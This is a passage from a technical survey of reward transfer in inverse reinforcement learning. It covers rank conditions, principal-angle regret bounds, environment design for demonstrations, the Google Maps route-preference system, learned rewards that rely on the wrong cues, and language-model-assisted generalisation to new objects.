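Later attempts to repeat the transfer results had mixed success. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) tests a modified algorithm on a maze with a moved wall and an ant with disabled front legs, and reports scores close to the expert's in all five trials. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes another variant, which solved the changed maze with erratic performance but failed to train a changed ant. The paper suggests the leg lengths Fu and colleagues chose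 may have made their test easier.

Gui and Doshi (2025), in *Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States*, argue that the transfer claims made for adversarial IRL and its successors lack theoretical guarantees. This is too harsh on adversarial IRL, which does have a theorem, although few realistic tasks are known to satisfy its conditions. In their ant example, an ant with other legs disabled will hold its legs in positions that the demonstrator rarely showed, so a reward that depends on leg positions may be unreliable even though it is state-only. The movement of the torso changes much less. They look for such stable features by comparing at least two source environments.

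### Do large environments meet the conditions?

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defend the method and blame its failures on the way people train it. They replace decomposability with a test on a single matrix P, which gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state under the demonstrator's policy. With |S| states and identity matrix I, they claim that the reward is recoverable up to a constant exactly when

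rank(P − I) = |S| − 1

The learner usually does not know P, so Zhang and colleagues model it as random, with every possible set of transition probabilities equally likely. A matrix has full rank when none of its singular values, which measure how much it stretches different directions, is zero. Using random matrix theory, which describes how random matrices behave as they grow, they prove that in a large environment exactly one singular value of P − I is zero and all the others are close to 1, so the condition holds with high probability. Their simulations with 900 and 2,500 states agree with this result.

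The random-matrix result is sound, but the rank condition does not guarantee that the reward is recoverable. Cao and colleagues' environment with one action meets the condition if that action can lead anywhere, yet it reveals nothing about the reward. The chessboard floor also meets it when a noisy demonstrator sometimes tries every move, but a bonus on the black squares would still go unnoticed. P averages over the actions, whereas a demonstrator's choices are informative only because different actions have different effects. The proof shows that a potential is constant if it adds nothing to the reward, but it needed to show that no other potential fits.

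Cao and colleagues' condition supports a version of the claim. If an environment has at least two actions and each has its own random transition probabilities, their effects almost certainly differ enough to identify a state-only reward. This is consistent with Fu and colleagues' success with 16 random states. But real environments rarely have such transitions. A robot on a warehouse floor can reach only a few neighbouring squares in one step, while in the random model it can jump from any square to any other. Zhang and colleagues extend their model to include some obstacles, but not to a floor where every move is local.

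Their practical advice does not depend on the theorem. They recommend learning the reward with PPO, a training algorithm that uses only fresh experience from the current policy, and then training the new policy with SAC, which needs less new experience because it reuses old experience. They argue that reusing old experience while learning the reward makes training unstable. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recommends the same combination but attributes the problem to the bonus SAC gives for randomness. Zhang and colleagues report significantly better transfer from this combination on tasks that included more complicated mazes and an ant with legs of twice the normal length. Poor training may therefore explain some of the earlier failures, but better training cannot recover information missing from the demonstrations.

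### When the target environment is known in advance

Most engineers don't need the generality of a theorem about all possible dynamics. If they know where the robot will work, they can focus on the parts of the reward that matter there.

*Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards* (Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues, 2021) traces how mistakes about the demonstrator's actions and the dynamics in a source environment affect performance in a known target environment. A wrong estimate of the dynamics distorts the reward in proportion to how much it changes the expected value of the next state. In the target, an error in the reward matters more the more often the agent visits the state where it occurs. With a discount factor of 0.9, an error of 0.1 in the reward at every step can change a policy's return by at most 1 point. The agent might overrate a bad policy by 1 point and underrate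 the best one by 1 point, so the regret is at most 2 points.

The learner should therefore study some parts of the source more than others. Metelli and colleagues' algorithm, TRAVEL, chooses which source states and actions to sample based on what the target requires. It assumes that the learner can sample any action in any state and ask what the demonstrator would do there. The analysis also assumes that every reward that fits the demonstrator's behavior in the source also fits what they would do in the target. The swapped buttons violate this assumption, so the results describe only the error caused by limited data, once some other assumption has resolved the ambiguity about the reward.

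Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, resolve the ambiguity with an *anchor*, which fixes the reward of a chosen action in every state. This supplies the one number per state that behaviour leaves undetermined. In a medical task, the anchor might be the reward for giving no treatment. An anchored reward can still depend on the action, unlike a state-only reward. The learner has demonstrations from the source environment but only records of ordinary transitions from the target, where the dynamics, the discount factor and the weight on randomness may all differ.

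In the usual approach, the learner first solves an equation for the source environment to get a reward, then holds that reward fixed and uses it in a second equation for the value of each action in the target environment. Any error from the first step carries over into the second. Hao and colleagues' coupled method solves both equations together, so the source solution can still adjust while the learner works on the target.

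To see why solving the equations together helps, suppose the source equation is q = 1 + 0.9q, whose solution is 10, but the fitting procedure stops at 9. The two-step method passes 9 on to the target. Putting 9 into the right-hand side of the equation gives 9.1, so the two sides differ by 0.1, which is called the *residual*. Dividing the residual by 1 − 0.9 gives 1, exactly the amount missing from the solution. Hao and colleagues prove that, close to the true solution, solving the equations together in effect adds this correction to the target equation. Under the two-step method, halving a small source residual halves the error it causes in the target. The coupled method cancels that direct effect, leaving only much smaller terms.

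The correction cannot fix errors in the equation itself. If poor data about the source dynamics changed the 0.9 to 0.89, the corrected answer would be about 9.09 instead of 10. The coupled method also involves solving a larger problem, and its guarantee requires the source data to cover the situations that the best target policy will encounter. Hao and colleagues do not claim that it performs best on every dataset.

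They compared the methods on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 patient states and 8 treatment combinations. The target differed from the source in its clinical dynamics, discount factor and weight on randomness. The learner had 25,000 episodes from the target but as few as 2,500 from the source, because expert demonstrations are usually scarcer than ordinary records. They also tried a variant that starts from the two-step solution and learns a correction to it. The table gives average results for 2,500 source episodes and a low weight on randomness in the target (0.05).

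| Measure (lower is better) | Two-step | Coupled | Two-step plus learned correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error in the value of target actions | 5.413 | 3.173 | 3.262 |
| Squared error in the value of target states | 83.38 | 6.739 | 6.415 |
| Squared error in the reward | 5.632 | 4.756 | 18.62 |
| Regret in the target | 0.171 | 0.168 | 0.168 |

The coupled method cut the error in state values by 92% but reduced regret by only about 2%. The two methods' policies were nearly the same, probably because most of the two-step method's error raised or lowered the values of all treatments in a state together, which doesn't change their ranking. Coupling is therefore more useful for predicting how well patients will do than for choosing their treatment, at least in this simulator. The last column also shows that reward error can be a poor predictor of transfer, since the variant with by far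 the largest reward error had the same regret as the coupled method.

All three methods depend on the anchor being right. If leaving a patient untreated is worse in some states than the anchor implies, more source data will only bring their estimates closer to the same wrong reward. Demonstrations under different dynamics could reveal the mistake. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies how to choose those dynamics so that the learner needs as few demonstrations as possible.

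## Learning from several environments

In the two-button example, watching the demonstrator under both wirings shows whether they want to reach room R or dislike the Left button. More generally, in any one environment, some changes to the reward would not affect the demonstrator's behaviour, and the dynamics determine which ones. If the learner watches the same goal pursued under several dynamics, the only changes it can't detect are those that would not affect behaviour under any of them.

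### What a second environment adds

The button example has four rewards to learn, one for each button and one for each room. Under the original wiring, behaviour doesn't determine three numbers, because shaping can assign any potentials z, p and q to the start, room R and room L. Shaping then adds 0.9p − z to the reward for Right, 0.9q − z to Left, −p to room R and −q to room L. After the swap, Right leads to room L and Left to room R, so the same potentials add 0.9q − z to Right and 0.9p − z to Left. A change to the rewards can therefore be undetectable from behaviour under both wirings only if p and q are equal.

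The remaining errors are harmless. The learner may be wrong by the same amount about both buttons, or by the same amount about both rooms, but every journey includes one press and one room, so these errors change every journey's total reward equally. The learned reward now ranks journeys correctly however the electrician wires the buttons.

Cao and colleagues treat the general case. Their formula gives the reward in terms of the demonstrator's policy π and the unknown values v. If the demonstrator has the same goal in two environments, the formula must give the same reward in both:

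λ log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s′)] = λ log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂E₂[v₂(s′)]

There is one such equation for each pair of state and action, and two unknowns for each state. The floor with 12 squares and 4 moves therefore has 48 equations for 24 unknowns. Behaviour cannot reveal a constant added to every reward, so at most 23 of the equations are independent.

*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* turns this into a test that a computer can run. For each action a, let T₁(a) and T₂(a) be the matrices of transition probabilities in the two environments. Place I − γ₁T₁(a) beside I − γ₂T₂(a), where I is the identity matrix, and stack the results for all the actions into one tall matrix M. For an environment with |S| states, the two demonstrators' policies determine the reward up to a constant exactly when

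rank(M) = 2|S| − 1

The two environments need not look very different. The condition held for all 100 randomly generated cases in the paper, each with 18 states and 5 actions. It also held for two versions of a 100-square grid that differed only in how often moves missed their intended square. Two demonstrators in the same environment can also be enough if they have different discount factors, meaning that one is more patient than the other.

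The button example fails the test because it leaves two numbers free instead of one. The agent can't influence whether it is facing the buttons or standing in a room, and the paper proves that no number of environments can pass the test when part of the state changes regardless of what the agent does. But transfer doesn't require full identification. The paper also shows that transfer to a particular target is possible exactly when watching the demonstrator there would add nothing to what the learner already knows. In a windy grid with 400 states, demonstrations under four different wind patterns were enough for transfer to other wind patterns, although the reward remained ambiguous.

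### When the rank condition misleads

The rank condition assumes that the learner knows the demonstrators' policies and the dynamics exactly. Cao and colleagues warned that statistical errors could make the solution unstable. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example in which the condition holds but the learned reward is the exact negative of the true one.

Their example has two states, A and B, and two actions. The demonstrator earns 1 point for each step spent in B and nothing in A. In one source environment, the next state is A with probability 75%, whatever the demonstrator does. In the other, the probability is 25%, except that one of the actions in A raises it by a small amount β.

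Suppose β is 0.01, the discount factor is 0.9 and λ is 1. The demonstrator then avoids the harmful action in A about 50.2% of the time. A demonstrator with the opposite reward, who loses a point for each step in B, would avoid it about 49.8% of the time. Telling the two apart would take tens of thousands of observed choices. The opposite reward therefore fits the data from both sources almost perfectly, even though the rank condition holds for any β above zero.

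In the third environment, one action in A keeps the agent there, while the other leads to B, which the agent can never leave. An agent with the opposite reward moves to B on only about 4% of its turns in A. It loses about 9.6 points when it starts in A and nothing when it starts in B, for an average loss of 4.81. (The formula printed in the paper describes a slightly different third environment, but the reported loss matches this one.)

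### Measuring the difference between two environments

The example fails because the demonstrator has almost no control in either source environment, so the two environments leave nearly the same reward changes undetected. The rank condition tests whether the undetected changes differ, but a learner with limited data also needs to know how much they differ.

If the rewards that fit each of two sources are pictured as a line, the true reward lies where the two lines cross. Limited data can only place the learned reward close to both lines. If the lines cross at right angles, a learned reward within 1 cm of both is at most about 1.4 cm from the true reward. If they cross at 2 degrees, it can be about 57 cm away.

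With more states, the feasible rewards form flat spaces with many dimensions, and two such spaces have several *principal angles* between them. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one space and any direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest among directions at right angles to those already used. For two environments, the first angle is always zero, because adding a constant to the reward does not change the optimal behaviour in either. The second angle, θ₂, measures how well the two environments together determine the rest of the reward. It is zero exactly when the rank condition fails.

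Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a reward learned from two sources transfers to any dynamics on the same states and actions, with a regret of at most

ε = ε̂ / (ησ sin²(θ₂/2))

Here ε̂ measures how far from optimal the demonstrators appear under the learned reward, and η and σ are constants that depend on the problem. When the angle is small, doubling it cuts the bound to about a quarter of its value.

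A second theorem covers a reward learned from one source. The regret in the target is then at most

ε = (2/η) × max(2ε̂/σ, D² sin²θ_max)

where θ_max is the largest principal angle between the source and the target, and D is the greatest distance between any two rewards that the learner considers. More demonstrations reduce the first term but not the second, which shrinks only if the target is more like the source or the learner considers a narrower range of rewards. A large difference between two environments is thus useful if the learner can watch the demonstrator in both, and harmful if it has to transfer a reward from one to the other.

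The constants in the two-source bound are too large for it to be useful in practice. For the 12-square floor with a discount factor of 0.9, λ equal to 1 and rewards whose absolute values add up to at most 1, the formula multiplies ε̂ by at least 10²². Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour point out that the bound is a worst-case guarantee and leave open how much it can be improved. The theorem does, however, provide a way to rank pairs of environments.

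Their experiment suggests that the ranking is informative about how well a learned reward will transfer. Wind sometimes pushed an agent on a grid one extra square, north for one demonstrator and east for the other. Stronger wind made the two environments more different and increased θ₂. The learned reward then transferred better to a grid with a south wind, and to a windless grid where each action had the effect of a different one, much like the swapped buttons.

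### Letting the learner choose the tasks

If some environments are more informative than others, a learner that can choose among them should need fewer demonstrations. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) study a person whose reward combines a known reward for the current task, such as parking a car, with an unknown reward that stays the same across tasks, such as one for courtesy to other drivers. They assume the unknown part depends only on the state.

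When the learner can design the tasks, it can find the unknown reward by binary search. In each state, the demonstrator can either stay put or move to a reference state worth zero. The learner adds a known bonus to each state and sees whether the demonstrator stays. If the demonstrator stays when the bonus is 0.5, the state's unknown reward is at least −0.5. Each demonstration halves the range of possible values for every state at once, so if the rewards lie between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations determine all of them to within 0.01. Seven is a small number, but each demonstration here shows what a perfect demonstrator would do from every starting state.

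Amin and colleagues also consider tasks that the learner does not choose. The learner proposes a policy for each task, and the person demonstrates a better one only if the proposal would lose more than ε. The learner keeps an ellipsoid of candidate rewards and acts on the one at its centre. Each correction rules out one side of the ellipsoid, and the learner fits a smaller ellipsoid around what is left. If the reward has d unknown numbers, the learner makes at most on the order of d² log(d/ε) mistakes, even if an adversary picks the tasks. No method can guarantee fewer than about d log(1/ε) mistakes.

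The limit on mistakes applies even if the learner never identifies the reward. If the same task keeps coming up, the learner can repeat the demonstrated behaviour, and its remaining uncertainty about the reward does no harm until a different task arrives. A person must then be there to correct the learner, and a frozen reward does not allow for that correction.

### Choosing environments by regret

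A learner often can't assign arbitrary rewards to the demonstrator, but someone can change the environment. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022) proposes a rule for choosing those changes. The learner keeps a probability distribution over rewards. For each environment it could build, it finds the policy with the lowest expected regret under that distribution. It then requests a demonstration in the environment where even this policy has high expected regret.

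In the button example, suppose the learner thinks it equally likely that the demonstrator wants room R or dislikes the Left button. Under the original wiring, pressing Right is optimal in both cases, so the expected regret is zero. After the swap, each button would lose 0.9 points in one of the two cases, so even the best policy has an expected regret of 0.45. The rule therefore selects the swapped wiring, where a demonstration would show which case is true.

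They tested the rule on a maze with three goals and several strips of lava, where the learner could add or move obstacles. It saw two demonstrations in each maze it chose. After three mazes, it had located all three goals and most of the lava. In a fixed maze, the demonstrator always went to the nearest goal, so the learner could not find the others. It did not find all the goals with random mazes either.

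Kleine Buening and colleagues adapted adversarial IRL to larger problems by giving each environment its own shaping term h and using a single state-only reward g for all of them. In simulations of a maze and three moving robots, the learner received 50 demonstrations in total. They then used the learned reward to train new policies in ten environments without demonstrations. In the table, 0 is the score of a random policy and 100 is the demonstrator's.

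| Method | Maze | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward from several environments, chosen by regret | 71 | 52 | 35 | 69 |
| Reward from several environments, chosen at random | 53 | 56 | 40 | 53 |
| Reward from one environment | 52 | 34 | 16 | 44 |
| Policy copied from one environment | 22 | −6 | −14 | 130 |

Using several environments clearly helped with the three robots. The evidence for choosing them carefully is weaker, since random choice did slightly better on Hopper and HalfCheetah, though by less than the margin of error. Rewards don't always transfer better than policies. On Swimmer, the copied policy was hardly affected by the changes in gravity and body shape, and it outperformed every learned reward by a wide margin.

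More demonstrations from a single environment did not make up for the lack of variety. In the continuous maze, the single-environment method did not improve significantly with more demonstrations, while the method that changed environments kept improving up to about 25 demonstrations.

### Choosing environments by information

Villin and colleagues choose environments by how much each would reveal about the reward, and prove how quickly regret falls when they do. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. An environment is informative about a change in the weights if that change would noticeably alter what the demonstrator does there. After each demonstration, the learner adds the information from that environment to a running total. It then compares the information each available environment would provide with that total.

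Suppose the learner has gathered 50 units of information about how much people dislike puddles, but only 2 about how much they dislike slopes. A floor that offers 25 more units about puddles has a gain of 25/50, or 0.5. A floor that offers 4 units about slopes has a gain of 4/2, or 2, so the learner picks that one. The full rule does the same for all combinations of features at once. If H is the total information so far and H_P is what environment P offers, the gain is the largest eigenvalue of

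H^(−1/2) H_P H^(−1/2)

The same quantity limits the regret. Once the learner has a reasonable first estimate of the reward, its regret in any available environment is at most the gain there multiplied by a measure of its remaining uncertainty. It therefore requests a demonstration in the environment where its estimated reward has the weakest guarantee. The amount of information depends on the true reward, which the learner doesn't know at the start, so the method begins with a round-robin warm-up that goes through the environments in turn.

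When the target is not one of the available environments, Villin and colleagues' bound on regret has two parts. The first is inversely proportional to the total number of demonstrations, up to logarithmic factors, and this rate does not depend on how many environments there are to choose from. The second is a bias that more data from the available environments cannot remove. It arises when behaviour in the target depends on some aspect of the reward that had no effect on behaviour in any of the sources. For example, a learner that has only seen level floors can't find out how people feel about slopes, however well it chooses among those floors.

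Villin and colleagues tested the method on sets of 100 random mazes, each with 49 squares and three goals of different values. A version without the warm-up phase reached the same worst-case regret with 20 demonstrations as round-robin did with 100. The version with the warm-up caught up after about 60. The proofs cover active choice only after a warm-up, so they don't apply to the version that did best.

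They also tested how well the rewards transfer to unfamiliar dynamics. The learner saw 100 demonstrations in total from a set of ten random environments with 20 states each. The table gives the worst regret, multiplied by 100, over 1,000 new environments. In the "even" sets, transfer between any two sources was about equally poor, while in the "uneven" sets it was good for some pairs and poor for others.

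| Method | Even set | Uneven set |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Information gain after warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues' regret rule | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Round-robin | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward from one source | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Policy copied from one source | 15.05 | 20.01 |

When the source environments were evenly varied, most of the benefit came from having several of them, and picking them round-robin did nearly as well as choosing carefully. Careful choice mattered more in the uneven sets, where many environments were redundant. In both cases, a reward learned from a single environment did worse than a policy copied from one. The usual argument that rewards transfer better than policies therefore held here only when the learner had seen several environments.

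### Why an unsolvable maze can be informative

The two selection rules differ on mazes in which the demonstrator cannot reach any goal. Kleine Buening and colleagues write that such mazes yield no information, and their rule tends to avoid them because no policy can do much better than any other. Villin and colleagues' rule often picks them. If the rest of the maze is open, a noisy demonstrator wanders at random, which shows that all the squares within reach are worth the same. The learner would otherwise have to establish this from many journeys towards a goal.

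Villin and colleagues are right about the model. Kleine Buening and colleagues also assume a noisy demonstrator in their maze experiment, so random wandering would have been evidence there too. But real people may provide less useful evidence. Someone in a maze with no path to the goal might stop moving, and the learner would wrongly infer that they liked the square where they stopped.

### Which feedback narrows the reward most

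A designer could also ask for other kinds of feedback instead of changing the environment. Larian and colleagues compare demonstrations, comparisons, corrections (the person improves on a route the robot took) and emergency stops (the person halts the robot partway). Stops narrowed the candidate rewards least, both with five pieces of feedback and with unlimited feedback, because a stop only compares a route with a shortened version of itself. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed them most, followed by corrections and then demonstrations.

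None of these can fully replace a second environment. Larian and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so comparing two routes gives information only about the weights of features on which they differ. If all routes in the source environment have the same value for some feature, even unlimited feedback of every kind leaves that feature's weight uncertain. A second environment can reveal the weight if its routes differ on that feature.

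They then tested a teacher who picks a few environments that together expose as many constraints on the reward as possible, and afterwards picks the feedback to give in each. They generated 50 small grids with the same true reward and held back ten for testing. The teacher's choices led to zero regret on the held-back grids for every kind of feedback, and to almost none in a similar set of grids with lava. The teacher used four to twelve environments on average, depending on the task and kind of feedback. Feedback drawn at random came from slightly more environments, but covered only a small fraction of the constraints and led to higher regret.

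The best kind of feedback also depended on the task. With randomly drawn feedback in the lava grids, emergency stops worked better than comparisons. People stop a robot when it is about to enter the lava, which is the most important thing to learn about, whereas two random routes rarely differ in how much lava they cross. These results suggest an upper limit on what careful selection can achieve, because the teacher already knows the true reward, while a learner would have to choose without knowing it.

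### What these methods assume

Apart from the continuous maze and the simulated robots, all these tests used environments with at most a few hundred states, few enough to list in a table. Villin and colleagues need to find the best policy for every available environment, which takes a lot of computation when there are many. Like Larian and colleagues, they also assume that the designer knows which features matter. If people care about noise but no feature measures it, varying the floor plan will not reveal that they care about it.

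The methods also depend on the demonstrator having the same goal everywhere. A driver who is late for work may care more about speed than the same driver at the weekend, in which case no single reward explains both sets of journeys. A learner can partly check for this using the equations. The 12-square floor gives 48 equations for 24 unknowns, and if the goal has changed, they will usually have no solution. With limited data, though, a small change of goal looks much like noise. When goals differ between tasks, the learner can still use what the goals have in common, which is the idea behind learning a prior from earlier tasks.

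## Larger environments and unfamiliar situations

A warehouse can grow while a move east still takes the robot one square east. But the floor now has thousands of squares instead of a dozen, and some of them hold things that no demonstrator dealt with. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's guarantees don't apply here because they assume that every environment has the same states and actions. The limit is now *coverage*, the part of the possible states and behaviours that the training data provide evidence about. The robot can know exactly how the larger warehouse works and still have no evidence about what people want in most of it.

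### Trade-offs that never came up

Greater distance to the goal can be enough to cause problems for a learned reward function. Suppose that reaching the goal earns 10 points, each step loses c points and staying put earns 0, with no discounting. On a small grid, the demonstrator is never more than 4 steps from the goal and always goes to it. The learner can infer that the longest trip was worth making, so 10 − 4c must be above zero and c below 2.5. Any smaller value of c would have led to the same behaviour, so more demonstrations from this person on this grid would not narrow the range.

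Now suppose that the true penalty c is 1 point per step, the learner has settled on 0.3, and the robot moves to a larger grid. At a distance of 20 steps, the trip gains points only if c is below 0.5. Using 0.3, the robot calculates a gain of 4 points, so it makes the trip and loses 10 points.

| Distance to the goal | Value of going, as learned (c = 0.3) | True value of going (c = 1) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
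| 4 | 8.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 12 | 6.4 | −2 | 2 |
| 20 | 4 | −10 | 10 |
| 33 | 0.1 | −23 | 23 |
| 34 | −0.2 | −24 | 0 |

The learned penalty for each step is wrong by 0.7 points. Over 4 steps the error adds up to 2.8 points, which is too little to change the decision, but over 20 steps it adds up to 14. The regret grows with the length of the trip until staying put scores higher even under the learned reward.

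A demonstrator whose mistakes follow the Bradley-Terry model would reveal a little more. At a distance of 4, they would stay put in about one of every 400 decisions if the cost is 1, and one of every 6,600 if it is 0.3, so telling the two costs apart would take roughly a thousand decisions. At a distance of 12, they would go only 12% of the time if the cost is 1, but 99.8% of the time if it is 0.3, so one or two decisions would usually be enough. The learner therefore needs a few demonstrations at distances where the two costs lead to different choices.

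### A very large environment with good coverage

Size is much less of a problem when the data grow with the environment. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes a system that learned route preferences on a road network with 200 million states. The system was trained on 110 million routes that people had taken while using the app for navigation. The researchers believed this was the largest published real-world study of IRL at the time.

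IRL takes a lot of computation at this scale because the learner has to plan routes again each time it updates the reward. The researchers saved time by modeling drivers as choosing somewhat randomly over the next ten steps and then taking the best route from there. This model trained 70% faster than the full maximum-entropy model and was slightly more accurate.

Worldwide, the best route under the learned reward exactly matched the driver's route on 49.6% of trips, compared with 42.8% for travel time plus hand-tuned penalties (for things like U-turns and unpaved roads) and 38.9% for the fastest route. The same reward works for any destination because the system stores a score for every road segment, and an ordinary search finds the best route to any address the user enters. A policy would need separate instructions for each destination.

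However, much of what the system learned was about particular roads. Across nine metropolitan areas, the hand-tuned method matched 42.7% of drivers' routes. A neural network that scored roads by features such as speed limit and surface matched 46.3%, a separate adjustable score for every road segment matched 49.3%, and the two combined matched 50.3%. One of these segment scores corrected for a map error in Nottingham, where a road was wrongly marked as private because it had a gate, although the gate was never closed. The system learned a large bonus for that segment because drivers kept using it, but the bonus would not help with a similar gate on a new road.

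The researchers trained a separate reward for each region of the world, and each was less accurate outside its own region. They attribute this to local preferences, but a reward that relied on cues peculiar to its region would also be less accurate elsewhere. The test therefore doesn't establish that people in different places want different things.

### New combinations of familiar features

In most environments, nobody can demonstrate what to do in every state. Arora and Doshi note that early methods, such as Abbeel and Ng's, needed demonstrations that covered all the states. Later methods describe each state by its features and predict the reward of an unseen state from its similarity to familiar ones. This works only if the learner has found the right features and combines them correctly.

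Suppose the demonstrator sometimes carried steel parts through the puddle in the warehouse, but carried cardboard boxes only over dry floor. A reward that adds up a separate score for each feature subtracts 4 points for the puddle, whatever the load. But carrying cardboard through it might ruin the delivery and lose all 10 points. The data includes journeys with cardboard and journeys through the puddle, but none that show what happens when the two are combined.

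A learned reward function can also rely on the wrong feature. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained neural networks directly on the true reward, which is cleaner evidence than human feedback. In one small gridworld, the agent earned 1 point for moving onto a goal block, which appeared in either the top left or the bottom right corner. The network's predictions closely matched the true reward. The researchers then measured which pixels most affected its output and tested their guess about how it worked on images they had made up. When they deleted the goal block, the network gave about 1 point, although the agent had reached nothing. When they added a second block and put the agent on one of the two, it gave about 0. The network had learned to give a point whenever no goal block was visible, which in training happened only when the agent was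 covering it.

Michaud and colleagues next used this reward to train agents in a gridworld that always had two goals. The learned reward was wrong throughout, giving about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly below 0 otherwise. The agents still did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward, because reaching a goal scored higher than not reaching one. Michaud and colleagues also describe a thought experiment, which they did not run, in which the learned reward would fail badly. If the gridworld contained an object that made every goal block vanish, an agent would earn a point for touching it under the learned reward but nothing under the true reward.

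They found a similar pattern in Seaquest, an Atari game. The network relied mostly on the score display, which changes when the player earns a point. Without the display, its output became much noisier, yet agents trained on that output still earned 540 points, or 58% of what agents earned with the true reward. With the display, they earned 712 points, or 41%. Finding that a reward relies on the wrong cue is therefore a good reason to test it further, but does not show how much regret the reward will cause in a particular environment.

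### Rewards that fit the demonstrations too closely

A learned reward may be highest in the right place but give an agent little guidance on how to get there. In *BC-IRL*, Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used four demonstrations of a point moving to the centre of a square from different directions. Adversarial IRL learned an X-shaped reward, high along the demonstrated paths and low everywhere else. Its discriminator only has to separate the demonstrator's steps from the learner's, which does not require the reward to rise steadily towards the goal between the paths.

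BC-IRL instead evaluates a reward by how well it trains a policy. The learner updates its policy using the current reward, compares the policy's actions with the demonstrator's, and adjusts the reward so that training on it brings the actions closer together. The policy explores places away from the demonstrations during training, so the reward has to give useful guidance there too. In the square, the learned reward had a smooth peak around the goal.

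Szot and colleagues then trained new policies from starting points that the demonstrations did not cover. After 5 million training steps, the average distance from the goal was 0.04 with BC-IRL's reward and 0.53 with adversarial IRL's. After 15 million steps, the distance with adversarial IRL's reward had fallen to 0.08. That X-shaped reward was highest very near the goal, so most of the gap came from slow training rather than a wrong objective.

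Another test used a simulated robot arm. The learner saw 100 demonstrations of the arm reaching for points inside a cube 20 cm wide. New policies then had to reach for points in a cube 55 cm wide, which has about 21 times the volume. They succeeded 76% of the time with BC-IRL's reward and 34% with adversarial IRL's. Copying the demonstrator's actions worked 35% of the time, so adversarial IRL's reward, which fitted the demonstrations too closely, was no better than a copied policy.

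Szot and colleagues chose tasks where all that mattered was getting close to the goal. But the four demonstrations would also fit people keeping to the paths across a lawn. In that case, the X-shaped reward would be the right one, and BC-IRL's reward would send robots over the grass.

### Comparing environments to find the right features

Gui and Doshi compare their source environments with a single shared encoder, a network that compresses each state into 16 numbers for the simulated ant and 10 for Half-Cheetah. Training with a discriminator favors keeping whatever distinguishes the expert from the learner, and the reward depends only on the compressed state. In both tasks, the trained encoder was most sensitive to forward speed, which is a sensible thing to reward in a running robot.

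The comparison improved transfer to a cheetah with different working legs. A cheetah with no disability scored 5,835 when trained on a reward learned from two others, one with a disabled rear leg and one with a disabled front leg. An expert scored 6,420, and the best competing method scored 4,513. Rewards learned from only one of the two disabled cheetahs led to scores of 3,159 and 3,352.

The method failed when the target relied on something missing from both sources. In one test, leg 0 was disabled in both source ants but was the only working leg in the target. The target ant scored 152, while an expert scored 1,655, and three rival methods did about as badly as the method. A reward that depended only on forward speed should have worked for this ant too, so the learned reward must still have depended on the legs. One expert demonstration from the target raised the score to 1,397.

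Gui, Doshi and Banerjee (2026), in *ConTraIRL*, test new combinations more directly. Each of their environments pairs dynamics, such as a level of friction, with a goal, such as a running speed. The learner has seen the target environment's dynamics and goal before, but never together. On Half-Cheetah, the method from 2025 achieved 97% of the expert's return when only the dynamics changed, but 55% when the pairing was new. The new method, which uses separate encoders for dynamics and goals, achieved 95% on the new pairings.

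These results required some expert data from the target, where the learner saw 20% of the states in one expert run. When Gui and colleagues reduced this to 10%, the new method's return fell to 53% of the expert's. It fell to 27% with 5% of the states and to 4% with none, even though the learner had received labels for the dynamics, the goal and the current stage of the task. The three other methods also scored close to zero with no expert states. Experience with each part separately was not enough for any of these methods to handle the combination.

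### New kinds of object

A learner has even less information to draw on when it meets a new kind of object or task. Gui and Doshi tried to train a robot to scratch an itch using a reward learned for feeding a disabled person. Both tasks require the robot to move its arm precisely to a spot on the person's body. With the learned reward alone, the robot scored −20.1, far below the expert's −1.2. The score rose to −3.8 once they added a bonus for reaching the itch, which meant supplying the new goal themselves.

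*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) uses a language model to relate new objects to old ones without changing the learned reward. The model first compares a person's demonstrations with other trajectories, such as those from a shortest-path planner, and writes a short description of what the person seems to want. For someone who puts a paintbrush in a backpack, this might be "pack art supplies". When the robot later encounters a lump of modelling clay, the model classifies the clay as relevant or irrelevant to that intent. If the clay is relevant, the robot scores it as if it were the paintbrush. Otherwise, the robot treats it as an irrelevant object.

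GIFT was tested on four simulated tabletop tasks with more than 50 unseen objects, and scored on how often its reward picked the trajectory that the person would prefer out of two. It did about 20% better than the next-best method at packing a backpack and storing things in a drawer, and about 7% better on two simpler tasks. A method that matched objects by appearance confused a paintbrush with a broomstick, and one that matched them by description confused it with a toothbrush. A language model that matched objects without first inferring an intent missed many relevant ones. Tests with a physical robot arm gave similar results.

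GIFT's success depends on knowledge that is not in the demonstrations. Packing a paintbrush also fits the intent "pack painting supplies", which would exclude the clay. The language model chooses between the two intents using its general knowledge of what people usually mean, so it acts as a prior over rewards. This prior is useful, but the researchers acknowledge that the model may describe the intent too broadly or too narrowly. GIFT also does not measure its confidence or decline to answer when unsure. The experiments assumed accurate text descriptions of each object, which a robot's cameras may not provide.

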